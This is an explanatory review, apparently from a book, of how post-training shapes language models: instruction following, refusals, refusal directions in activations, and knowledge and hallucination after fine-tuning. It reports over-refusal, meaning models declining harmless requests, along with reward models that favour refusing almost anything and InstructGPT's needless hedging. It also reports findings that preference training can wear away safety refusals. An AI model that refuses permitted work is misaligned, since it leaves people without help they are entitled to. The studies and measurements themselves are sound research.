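| Players' ratings with chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |
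| Three handwritten rules | 24.4 | – |

A Llama model trained only on poems answered a question about the names of US states in ordinary prose, describing geographical features and early settlers. The version trained on mathematics also gave a sensible answer, although such models tended to end every response with four hash signs and a number, as the solutions in their training data did. They closely followed the style of their training data only when the request was itself a mathematics problem. However, a model trained on chess games produced a chess game whatever the request. Hewitt and colleagues speculate that this is partly because nearly all games open with one of a few moves, which makes the start of every answer too predictable.

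The three rules show how simple the necessary change can be. One raises the probability of ending the text as the response gets longer, and another penalises tokens that the response already contains. The third raises or lowers the probabilities of 15 specific words and symbols by fixed amounts. For instance, it lowers those of "I" and "should", words the base model tended to start mistaken refusals with. At every step, software multiplies the base model's probability for each token by a factor from the rules and rescales the results. This has the same form as the optimum of preference training, applied token by token, with a "reward" that does not depend on what the instruction says.

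Removing the rule about ending the text lowered the win rate the most, from 24.4% to 10.4%. Much of what looks like following an instruction is therefore giving one answer and stopping. The rules do not produce a good assistant, though. Hewitt and colleagues concede that only one of the three sample responses they print answers the question well, and a model that wins a quarter of its comparisons with a lightly tuned 7-billion-parameter model would disappoint most users today.

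These results help explain why InstructGPT's instruction following transfers to other languages and to code. The base model had already learned French in pretraining, as the three story requests it wrote in French show, but it didn't tend to answer requests. A change that makes answers more likely in general also makes French answers more likely. Training on English prompts can produce that change for the same reason that training on poems can.

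The transfer was incomplete, as InstructGPT often responded in English to instructions in other languages. One would expect this if training had favoured writing in English as well as answering. Ouyang and colleagues reported all this from examples and did not count how often the model succeeded. The explanation also requires that the base model can already do the task, since practice at answering in English would not teach it a language missing from pretraining.

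Based on their experiments, Hewitt and colleagues warn that a company fine-tuning a base model for one job may unintentionally produce a general chatbot, and should test it for safety as one.

### What preference training adds to SFT

The model usually answers already before preference training starts. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT to its SFT model 73% of the time, so preference training improved the responses in ways they noticed.

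InstructGPT obeyed explicit constraints, such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less", more often than GPT-3 did, and it more often attempted the right task. This comparison covers SFT and reinforcement learning together, so it can't show which of them caused the improvement, but there is reason to expect preference training to help with constraints. SFT scores a model on one token at a time against an example answer, and a response that runs to three good paragraphs when the user wanted two contains hardly any unlikely tokens. A labeler who compares whole answers can mark the overlong one down, and the reward model can learn from that judgment.

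The model also has to judge how much to say, and here the training overshot. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT responded that nobody could predict this accurately, listed the factors involved and offered several outcomes, although the pumpkin would almost certainly break apart. Ouyang and colleagues had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain matters, and they suspect that the reward model learned to give hedged answers higher scores in general.

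InstructGPT also sometimes answered questions as if their false premises were true. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, GPT-3 produced a string of absurd questions and answers. InstructGPT described benefits that "some experts believe" in, then added that no hard scientific evidence supported these theories. Ouyang and colleagues attributed the error to a shortage of training prompts with false premises. They also found that InstructGPT did worse when a request combined several constraints, such as a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. Preference training had not removed the limits on the model's ability to do what an instruction asks.

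### Does usable mean more capable?

Teaching a model to answer adds little to its capability, if capability means the best that anyone can get out of it. It matters more to a company that sells access to the model, since few customers want to spend an hour looking for a prefix. It also took little computation compared with training GPT-3. Training the largest InstructGPT with reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work at a quadrillion operations per second), and SFT took 4.9, against 3,640 for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that further work on alignment would help OpenAI more with its customers' tasks than larger models would.

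Sam Bowman, a language-model researcher, informally defines alignment as getting systems that have useful skills to use those skills reliably for what we want, according to lecture slides from Princeton University. On this definition, successful alignment always makes a model more useful. Some people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI see that as a drawback. The forum post *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* argues that RLHF makes AI more useful, so companies adopt it to get ahead, which leads to more development of AI capabilities. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues more broadly that much alignment work, however well meant, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

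Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argued that researchers need to build the basic solution before they can study its failures, and that RLHF had so far mattered little commercially because imitating good answers worked nearly as well. He thought other developers would have adopted RLHF once it did matter. He also argued that avoiding it would leave people underestimating what their models could do, and that progress would be more abrupt when they found out. He accepted that RLHF makes AI systems more useful and so has some indirect effect on the pace of development.

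*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* appeared two months after ChatGPT, which dominated the replies. One commenter attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which they saw as the only substantial difference from GPT-3. Christiano disagreed. He thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT as a conversational assistant and made it easy to try, and that the public had not noticed how far models had come since GPT-3. He thought SFT on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. The commenter replied that writing such dialogues would have been much more laborious, and that RLHF gave finer control, especially over what a chatbot must not say.

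Both sides looked for a natural experiment. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with supervised methods and its successor, text-davinci-003, with PPO against a reward model. Christiano judged the difference between the models real but modest. Others pointed out that the two might also differ in their pretraining data or in other methods.

The commenter's preferred example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so erratically in early 2023 that he considered it commercially unviable. But it was only a guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and another participant thought Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly. The InstructGPT comparison is better controlled than either case, because the SFT and RLHF models shared a base model and a team of labelers. The RLHF model's 73% win rate suggests that Christiano's "nearly as well" overstated how well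 imitation works, at least for the data OpenAI had. But the commenter was mainly concerned with how a chatbot behaves when users try to provoke it, and raters' preferences on ordinary requests are weak evidence of that.

Another critic argued that safety researchers' work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that doing something earlier has its own effects, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits.

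The first commenter estimated that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to investment in AI, out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano was willing to accept an increase of that size. Christiano guessed that it might bring forward human-level AI by one or two weeks. The commenter guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because he expected more of the new money to go directly towards building such systems and feared a race between Google and Microsoft. They still disagreed about how companies and investors respond to a useful product, which experiments on what RLHF does inside a model could not have resolved.

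## How refusals appear

A model refuses when it declines to do all or part of what a request asks. Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) searched public post-training datasets for refusals and, in *Cannot or Should Not?*, divide them into two broad kinds. In a "cannot" refusal, the model lacks the information or tools that the task needs. In a "should not" refusal, the model may well be able to answer, but the answer could do harm. Base models also refuse, although von Recum and colleagues describe both kinds as behaviour that models learn in post-training, which was the usual view.

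### Refusals before any assistant training

Kissane and colleagues found in 2024 that base models already refuse some harmful requests, according to *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025). They gave 100 such requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) in a simple layout with one line for the user and one for the assistant. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and their chat versions refused 90%, so post-training roughly doubled the refusal rate in these models.

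The layout probably accounts for some of the base models' refusals, because a polite refusal is a plausible next line when the text labels the next speaker as an assistant. Refusal rates also vary considerably between models. Du and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, so it already distinguished the two to some degree. Both teams counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", which can miss refusals worded differently.

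A model may refuse requests even if its fine-tuning data contains no examples of refusals. *Ethics-Based Refusals Without Ethics-Based Refusal Training* (1a3orn, 2025) explains how this could happen. Recent base models have trained on web conversations in which chatbots refuse requests, so they can pick up chatbots' manner in pretraining, including a readiness to decline certain topics. Fine-tuning such a model to behave like a chatbot may then lead it to refuse.

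LLaMA 1's pretraining data predates ChatGPT, yet the model still refused about half of the harmful requests, so leaked ChatGPT transcripts can't be the whole explanation. Pythia 12B, another model trained on older text, refused 13% in the same kind of layout, though much of its output was nonsense. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, whereas those of its chat version, Vicuna, included long moral explanations. Some of LLaMA 1's were statements like "I don't understand" or "I don't know how", which people often write online. The Qwen and Gemma base models, which came after ChatGPT, often produced refusals much like those of their chat versions. Pretraining on ordinary human text therefore seems to be enough to produce some refusals, and the more polished ones may well come from other chatbots' output.

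### What example refusals teach

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can produce a high refusal rate without preference training. In tests by Du and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on the Tülu 3 SFT data refused 99% of harmful requests, compared with 21% for the base model, and only 1% of harmless ones. Meta's Instruct version, which had gone through every stage of post-training, refused 98% of harmful requests and no harmless ones. We can't tell from this comparison what preference training contributed, because Meta's model did not start from the Tülu 3 one.

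A model may refuse requests on topics that its fine-tuning examples didn't cover. 1a3orn fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Mistral base model on 6,000 questions with answers. Of these, 45% were ordinary factual questions, 45% had answers written from a Catholic point of view, none of them refusals, and 10% had refusals with no moral content, in response to gibberish or to questions that needed live data. The model then refused requests on Catholic grounds. 1a3orn chose Catholic teaching because ordinary chatbots don't refuse on those grounds, so chatbot transcripts that leaked into the base model's training data are unlikely to explain the result.

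The trained model refused about 80% of roughly 40 requests that conflicted with Catholic teaching, such as one for arguments in favour of abortion. It refused 8% of 40 requests meant to be unrelated. When 1a3orn left out the non-moral refusals, the model refused only about 17% of the conflicting requests and dodged another 17%. It often stated its disapproval but still supplied the arguments.

The model had separately learned a set of opinions and a way of declining requests, and it combined them. Examples of "cannot" refusals were enough to make "should not" refusals common. 1a3orn calls the results preliminary. The tests are small, and another language model judged the responses.

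### How preference training can wear refusals away

Preference training strengthens refusals if the preferred answers in the data are refusals. Most preference data is about other things, so its effect on refusals is a by-product. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) measured this by-product and found that it depended on the last text the model was trained on before SFT.

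Six copies of OLMo 2 1B, taken early in pretraining after 49 billion tokens, each trained on 500 million more tokens from a different source. The sources were ordinary web text, web text with a different filter, mathematics, synthetic educational text, writing about norms and how models should behave, and safety text. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. All six copies then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, which included refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose collection in which an AI system had scored the answers.

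After SFT, the copies behaved almost identically. Averaged over three tests, the web-text copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text copy 88.2%. DPO lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the web-text copy and 24.0 points in the safety-text copy, which left the safety-text copy about seven points ahead. No test of refusal, instruction following or general ability after SFT had predicted this gap.

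DPO reduced refusals even though its data did not target them. Training that favours full, helpful answers changes parameters the model uses for every prompt, and these pairs did little to reinforce refusals. Reinforcement learning on arithmetic had a similar effect. Lu and colleagues rewarded the SFT versions of the two copies for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points for the web-text copy and 6.1 points for the safety-text copy.

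Several controls support the result:

- **Order.** Two more copies trained on the same safety text and the same filtered web text in opposite orders. On the harmful requests in XSTest, the copy that had the safety text last lost 34.8 points of refusal, and the one that had it first lost 50.7.
- **No extra pretraining.** A copy that went straight to SFT and DPO lost 37.8 points overall, more than the web-text copy.
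- **Another model.** With Pythia 1B, the losses were 25.3 points after web text and 10.5 after safety text.
- **Refusal phrases.** The writing about norms contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, so the model had probably not just memorised the phrases.

The same 500 million tokens of extra text gave less protection when they made up a smaller share of pretraining. The protection fell from 9.1 points at the early starting point to 3.0 after 504 billion tokens and about 0.5 after 4 trillion, when both copies still refused about 85% of harmful requests after DPO. The large losses may therefore have occurred partly because the model was small and had barely begun pretraining. The safety-text copy also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' outputs were. Lu and colleagues could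 not identify the mechanism behind the protection. DPO had changed the parameters of both copies by almost the same amount.

A study of Hausa, a major West African language, suggests a tidier division of labour. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, concluded that SFT taught a model how to refuse and DPO taught it when. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already a chat model, and trained it on Hausa translations of safety data. These are their results for the 3,000 examples that people had corrected by hand:

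| Model | Harmless requests refused, % | Quality of Hausa in response to harmful requests (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before Hausa training | 9.6 | 0.02 |
| After SFT | 40.5 | 0.24 |
| After SFT and DPO | 11.0 | 0.02 |

SFT did improve the language of the refusals, but it also caused many needless ones. The claim about DPO is much weaker. On both measures, the model after DPO is almost back where it was before any Hausa training. The sample outputs also look similar, and both versions answered a question about a Hausa food in Chinese. DPO seems to have largely undone the SFT rather than taught the model when to refuse.

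The refusal rate on harmful requests was 100% for every version, so it can't distinguish them. The automatic judge counted any response without harmful content as safe. When asked how to steal from a shop, the original model produced garbled sentences about the shop, which counted as a refusal. Lemofouet and colleagues warn that a model may look safe in a language only because it can hardly write in it.

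### The refusal direction

Researchers have also looked for refusal inside the model. At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. To estimate a refusal direction, they average the activations over many harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones:

refusal direction = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

Researchers can then add this direction to the activations while the model processes a harmless request. If the model now refuses, the direction has some causal effect on refusing.

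Du and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, using directions from the base model, the Tülu 3 SFT model and Meta's Instruct model. Without any intervention, all three refused at most 1% of harmless requests. With a direction added, they refused these percentages:

| Source of the direction | Added to base | Added to SFT | Added to Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59 | 85 | 8 |
| SFT | – | 100 | 98 |
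| Instruct | – | – | 100 |

The base model's refusal direction hardly affected the Instruct model and had little geometric similarity to either trained model's direction. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction, whereas they found that the direction separating true statements from false ones barely changed. The table shows one exception, though the transfer was partial at best. The base direction worked well on the SFT model, even better than on the base model, but it failed to reduce the SFT model's refusals of harmful requests.

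Kissane and colleagues found that adding a chat model's refusal direction to the base model made it refuse far more often in Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2. They concluded that fine-tuning mostly strengthens mechanisms that pretraining has already built. In LLaMA 1, the chat and base models seemed to refuse in less similar ways.

These findings can both be true. If a chat model's direction works in the base model, the base model's later layers can already turn that signal into a refusal, but the base model may not produce the same signal when it processes a harmful request. In a base model that refuses only a fifth of harmful requests, the average difference may mostly reflect the requests' subject matter and only slightly the decision to refuse. On this reading, post-training strengthens the link between recognizing harm and a response the model could already give. Neither team tested this explanation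 directly.

The refusal direction also depends on the training method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models with 8 or 9 billion parameters to refuse, each in three separate ways: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that began with written reasoning about whether the request was safe, and ORPO, which learns from preference pairs, as DPO does, but without a reference model. In all three models, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. The directions from ordinary SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from SFT with reasoning.

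Nguyen and colleagues then measured which components contributed to a refusal and found that they differed by model and training method. In Llama 3.1 8B after SFT, the largest effect came from a single attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, and it worked against refusing. After training with reasoning, the largest effect came from one of the blocks that process each token separately. In Gemma 2 9B, SFT and ORPO spread the effect almost evenly over many components.

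Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a single direction is only an approximation, since other recent work finds several independent directions involved in refusal. They also left out methods that sample new answers during training, so their results are not direct evidence about RLHF in the strict sense.

### Refusing too much

Over-refusal means declining a request that the model should have answered. XSTest measures it with harmless requests that sound dangerous, the way a question about killing a computer process might. Nguyen and colleagues used 250 of these, along with 420 harmful requests from another test, some of them disguised. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of harmless requests refused and the second is the percentage of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer:

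| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 6.0 / 65.5 | 0.4 / 72.1 | 17.2 / 33.3 |
| SFT | 59.6 / 34.3 | 36.0 / 31.0 | 62.4 / 7.4 |
| SFT with reasoning | 42.8 / 6.7 | 0.8 / 7.9 | 24.0 / 4.3 |
| ORPO | 34.4 / 1.2 | 31.6 / 0.0 | 32.0 / 3.8 |

Among the trained versions, the plain SFT models refused the most harmless requests and answered the most harmful ones. ORPO improved both numbers in every model, so here preference training made the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Gemma trained with reasoning scored almost perfectly on harmless requests, but on a second set of harmful requests it gave harmful answers 38.6% of the time, compared with 3.4% for the ORPO version.

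The comparison is not fully controlled because the training sets differed. ORPO needs preference pairs, so its training set had 11,179 prompts and a different make-up, whereas both kinds of SFT used 20,000. The refusal counts also vary somewhat between runs. When Nguyen and colleagues ran one Gemma model twice under the same settings, it refused 18 of 256 harmless prompts in one run and answered those 18 in the other.

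The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness that leads to over-refusal goes back to the first preference datasets. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic collected two sets of comparisons. In one, workers chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. In the other, as *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes, they wrote prompts meant to draw out harmful responses and compared the responses for harm. The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and found that the two aims often conflicted. Users could much more easily provoke harmful responses from models trained only on the helpfulness data.

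This way of collecting data can encourage over-refusal. If nearly every prompt in the harmlessness set invites harm, the reward model gets few examples in which refusing is a mistake. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained small reward models on the same data. Those trained only on the harmlessness half preferred the refusal in 98.7% of cases where the model should refuse, but preferred the answer in only 5.8% of cases where it should answer. Guessing would give 50%, so these reward models had learned to favour refusals for almost any request.

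When the two halves were mixed, the resulting reward models got only 68% right of the cases in which the model should answer and at least one specialised reward model was right. Tanwar and Atanasova traced some of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness to individual neurons, and found that nearly half of the neurons most associated with one aim were also associated with the other. Copying the activity of these shared neurons from a helpful model into a mixed one shifted its scores in the opposite direction to copying it from a harmless model. The reward models were based on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, which are tiny by current standards, and larger ones may have more capacity to keep the two aims separate.

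A single overall preference doesn't show when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Raters for *Safe RLHF* (2023) therefore ranked each pair of responses twice, once for each aim. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to become a serial killer, and the more complete response ranks higher for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness. Separate rankings let the developer decide how much weight to give each aim, instead of leaving each rater to make that choice without recording it.

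### From flat refusals to partial answers

A model can often avoid harm without refusing outright. For example, a question about a virus may have a safe general answer and a dangerous detailed one. A model trained only to comply or refuse will either give the dangerous details or give no answer.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe OpenAI's alternative, which it used for GPT-5. The older approach trained models to judge the user's intent from the prompt. This was brittle, and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, could refuse one request and fully answer another that asked for the same information. The newer approach judges the response. In SFT, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a safe but less detailed one, and a refusal with a reason and an alternative. Reinforcement learning then uses this reward:

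reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A response can count as helpful either because it does what the user asked or because it offers something else of use. With some invented scores, the effect for a risky technical question might look like this:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical detail | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
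| General guidance and a safe alternative | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Because the safety and helpfulness scores are multiplied, a response with a safety score of zero earns nothing, however helpful it is. A flat refusal also earns little, so training rewards the model for finding something useful that it can safely provide. OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing to match. The main test became whether a response would materially help someone do harm, though the model should still refuse anyone who states a clear intention to do harm.

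Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. They trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The version trained to give safe completions was safer on prompts that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Yuan and colleagues also report that it was more helpful and that its remaining failures were less severe.

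This test is better controlled than a comparison of GPT-5 with o3, which differ in many ways. Still, OpenAI wrote the policy, trained the models and designed the grading. The helpfulness scores also cover only responses that the grader rated safe, so the two averages may come from different sets of prompts.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on training models to give explanations and safer alternatives. It aims to keep the refusal while making the rest of the response more constructive.

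### The knowledge remains

A model that refuses a request by default may still be able to answer it. Preference training makes the unwanted answer less likely, but it has no step that deletes the facts behind that answer. Du and colleagues found that post-training barely changed where models store facts, although their tests used ordinary facts, such as which country a city is in. OpenAI's example is more direct, because if o3 answers one request and refuses another for the same information, it has that information in both cases.

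Experiments by Lu and colleagues suggest the same. Training their models to find common divisors made them refuse less, and it can't have taught them anything about the subjects they had refused to discuss. However, these models were very small, and a model that stops refusing may still give a useless answer.

A model may also fail to give a harmful answer because it lacks the knowledge, as with the Qwen model that could barely write Hausa. A refusal rate doesn't distinguish missing knowledge from knowledge the model has but won't provide. Assessing what a model could contribute to serious harm therefore requires measuring its knowledge of the subject separately from how often it refuses to discuss it.

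## What happens to factual knowledge

The best-known comparison of a model's knowledge before and after post-training is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave the base model and the finished model the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, including the LSAT for law school admission and theory tests for sommeliers. The base model averaged 73.7% and the finished model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability to pass exams came mainly from pretraining. The report calls the later training RLHF but also mentions supervised data, so the comparison covers post-training as a whole.

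Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average (AP exams are for university-level courses taught in American high schools):

| Exam | Questions | Base model, % | After post-training, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 100 | 67.0 | 72.0 |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5 | 67.5 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3 | 71.7 |
| SAT Math | 58 | 91.4 | 86.2 |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0 | 76.7 |
| Medical self-assessment | 1,080 | 77.9 | 74.7 |

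Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15. Many of these changes could be due to chance, since the ten-point gain on the GRE comes from four questions and the SAT loss from three. The drop of about 34 questions on the medical test is harder to explain by chance. The average gives a 25-question exam as much weight as one with 1,080. If every question counts equally, the finished model scores about 0.2 points lower than the base model instead of 0.3 higher, so the overall change is small either way.

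Each multiple-choice prompt began with solved problems and explanations, which helped the base model. For free-response questions, OpenAI used a simple request, which it judged probably favoured a model trained to follow instructions. A low free-response score for the base model would therefore have revealed little about what it knew. The multiple-choice result shows capability under good prompting, but not what the base model would do by default.

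The result also dates from 2023. Developers have since added long runs of RLVR, so GPT-4's flat average is a poor guide to how such training affects mathematics or science scores.

### Tracing a fact through the model

Two models can get the same exam score while using different knowledge, or the same knowledge in different ways. Du and colleagues looked inside base and trained models with a method called causal tracing. It uses pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", which differ only in their subject and have the same number of tokens. Each statement comes after four labelled examples, so that the model's next token should be TRUE or FALSE. The experiment then goes as follows:

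1. Run the model on the true statement and save its activations at every layer and every token.
2. Run it on the false statement, where it should favour FALSE.
3. Run the false statement again, but overwrite the activations at one layer and one token with those saved from the same place in the true run.
4. Measure how far this shifts the odds from FALSE towards TRUE.
5. Repeat for every layer and token, and average over many pairs.

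If copying one state flips the model's verdict, that state carried information the model needed. Averaging the results gives a map of where this happens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the positions that mattered were the subject (the city), the object (the country) and the last token, and they were nearly the same after post-training. Across seven sets of statements, the base model's map correlated at about 0.98 to 0.998 with the maps of the Tülu 3 SFT model and Meta's Instruct model. One set contained facts from the Tülu 3 training data, so the result also holds for facts that came up during fine-tuning.

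Maps for the Mistral 7B family matched almost as well, except in one comparison where the correlation was about −0.08. In that case, the SFT model mostly judged false statements to be true, so there was no correct verdict to trace.

The correlations somewhat overstate the similarity. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues set all values in the lower half of each map's range to zero, which removes small differences and makes the maps match exactly wherever both values were low. Even so, the maps differed at individual points by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Causal tracing also finds where a model uses information about a fact, which may not be where its parameters store the fact. At the earliest layers, for example, copying the state for "Paris" over the one for "Seattle" is almost the same as changing the word.

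Du and colleagues then copied activations between the base model and the trained model. Activations from the base model almost always changed the trained model's verdict, but activations from the trained model often failed to change the base model's. The trained model's later layers can still use the base model's representations of facts, and it has also developed new representations that the base model never learned to use.

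Du and colleagues suggest that a developer who corrects an outdated fact in a base model could transfer the correction to the trained model. Their tests, which used short statements with one-word verdicts, support the idea. But a fact that a model must combine with others in a long answer may not transfer as easily.

### Knowing and saying

A model may represent a statement as false and still write it. To find out whether post-training changes the internal distinction, Du and colleagues computed a truthfulness direction the way they computed the refusal direction, but from true and false statements instead of harmful and harmless requests. They then used the direction to classify statements on topics that had played no part in computing it. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B:

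| Statements about | Base direction in base model, % | Instruct direction in Instruct model, % | Base direction in Instruct model, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish vocabulary | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors' home countries | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Classes of animals | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Symbols of elements | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Assorted scientific facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

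In the Instruct model, the base model's direction worked about as well as the Instruct model's own, and better for Spanish vocabulary and inventors. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction in the Instruct model's activations also shifted verdicts between TRUE and FALSE about as effectively as using the Instruct model's own direction.

The exception is the city statements, where the base direction's accuracy rose from 81% in the base model to 96% in the Instruct model. The direction was the same in both, so post-training must have separated true and false city statements more clearly along it. That could make facts already stored in the model easier to use without adding new ones.

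TruthfulQA tests whether a model answers truthfully when a false answer, such as a popular myth or saying, is common in human writing. The 2022 InstructGPT paper reported a small but significant improvement over GPT-3 on this test for all but the smallest model. When the prompt told the models to respond "I have no comment" if they were unsure, InstructGPT tended to give true but uninformative responses, while GPT-3 was worse at avoiding falsehoods.

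The gain was larger for GPT-4. OpenAI reports that the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and that the large improvement came after post-training. When asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, the post-trained model chose "yes" instead of the answer that repeated the proverb. It still missed a question about a guitarist named Elvis whose father was an actor, choosing Presley instead of Perkins.

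Post-training raised GPT-4's TruthfulQA score but barely changed its average exam score, which suggests that the model mostly learned to choose true answers more often, not that it learned more facts. For example, a base model is very likely to continue a sentence about old dogs with the proverb that you can't teach them new tricks. Training on the preferences of raters who favor true answers makes that continuation less likely. However, OpenAI had not checked whether its post-training data contained TruthfulQA questions, so the model may have learned some of the corrections directly. The GPT-4 Technical Report also shows that the model's confidence became a worse guide to its accuracy after post-training.

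### When fine-tuning teaches new facts

In principle, SFT can teach a model new facts. If a training answer contains a fact that was missing from pretraining, training raises its probability like that of any other text. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether learning new facts this way also makes a model more likely to hallucinate, which means presenting plausible but false statements as fact.

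The researchers first had to establish which facts the model could already recall. They asked PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, each question with ten different sets of worked examples and collected 170 answers. They classed a fact as highly known if the model's top answer was right with every set of examples, and as maybe known if it was right with only some. If the right answer appeared only among the more random samples, the fact was weakly known, and if it never appeared, the fact was unknown. About 36% of the facts in their dataset, which came from Wikidata, were unknown. The classification held up well, since the model answered at most 3.2% of unknown test questions correctly after any version of the fine-tuning.

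They then fine-tuned the model on question-and-answer sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions asked about other facts, so the model could not have learned the answers during fine-tuning. The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Performance on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, the unknown examples did almost no harm, and removing them made little difference.

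After 50 passes, the model could reproduce every training answer, and the damage was clear. A simple formula fitted the results well:

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned)

Both quantities in brackets are shares of the whole training set, and accuracy is in percentage points, so learning unknown examples equal to a tenth of the training set lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points. The effect was similar but smaller for kinds of fact that were absent from fine-tuning. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founder of an organisation.

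Training on a single category of facts makes the difference plainer. In each cell, the first number is accuracy at the best stopping point and the second is accuracy after 50 passes:

| Facts used in fine-tuning | All test questions, % | Highly known test facts, % |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 / 40.0 | 98.7 / 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 / 43.2 | 98.4 / 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 / 35.4 | 95.0 / 73.5 |
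| Unknown | 37.5 / 25.8 | 95.6 / 55.8 |

A model trained for long enough on facts it didn't know got almost half of the easiest questions wrong, although it had answered nearly all of them correctly earlier in training. Training on facts the model could recall only some of the time worked best. It raised accuracy on other facts of that kind to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on facts the model already recalled reliably. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model's existing knowledge noticeably more reliable without teaching it any new facts about the test questions.

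Gekhman and colleagues tested one model on short factual questions alone. They cite related work with consistent results, including an experiment in which Lin and colleagues trained a model on text written with or without the help of retrieved documents. The version trained on text written with them became less factual, presumably because it learned to imitate statements that its existing knowledge did not support. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 took such findings into account and kept their instruction data in line with what the model had learned in pretraining.

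Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, controlled what the model knew more tightly by inventing people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They taught a base model about some of these people through further pretraining and left the rest unknown. They ran the main experiments on Qwen2.5 1.5B, with checks on a Llama model and on Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters.

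When the fine-tuning examples for one attribute, such as field of study, were about people the model did not know, its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people it had already learned about. Accuracy on real-world questions also fell. Accuracy on the other three attributes fell less, probably because the fine-tuning data still included examples of those attributes for people the model knew.

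The harm depended on how the new facts were distributed. When the questions about an attribute covered many known people and a few unknown ones, accuracy fell slowly at first. When they covered only unknown people, even a small number of examples did severe damage. The same pattern appeared with real facts. Adding a small set of examples on an entirely unfamiliar topic may therefore do more harm than the set's share of the training data suggests.

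The harm also spread from one kind of task to another. Dang and colleagues put unknown facts into reasoning exercises, such as deciding whether two people's subjects belong to the same field. Performance then fell more on direct factual questions than on most of the other reasoning exercises.

The researchers connected the errors to the model's attention heads. After training on new facts, the model paid less attention to the person's name and relied more on the surrounding words. This makes sense when the name is unfamiliar, because the name gives the model nothing to look up, while the wording of the question at least indicates that the answer should be a field of study. A model that learns to answer this way will guess a plausible field even for someone it has already learned about. The errors spread most easily to questions with similar wording.

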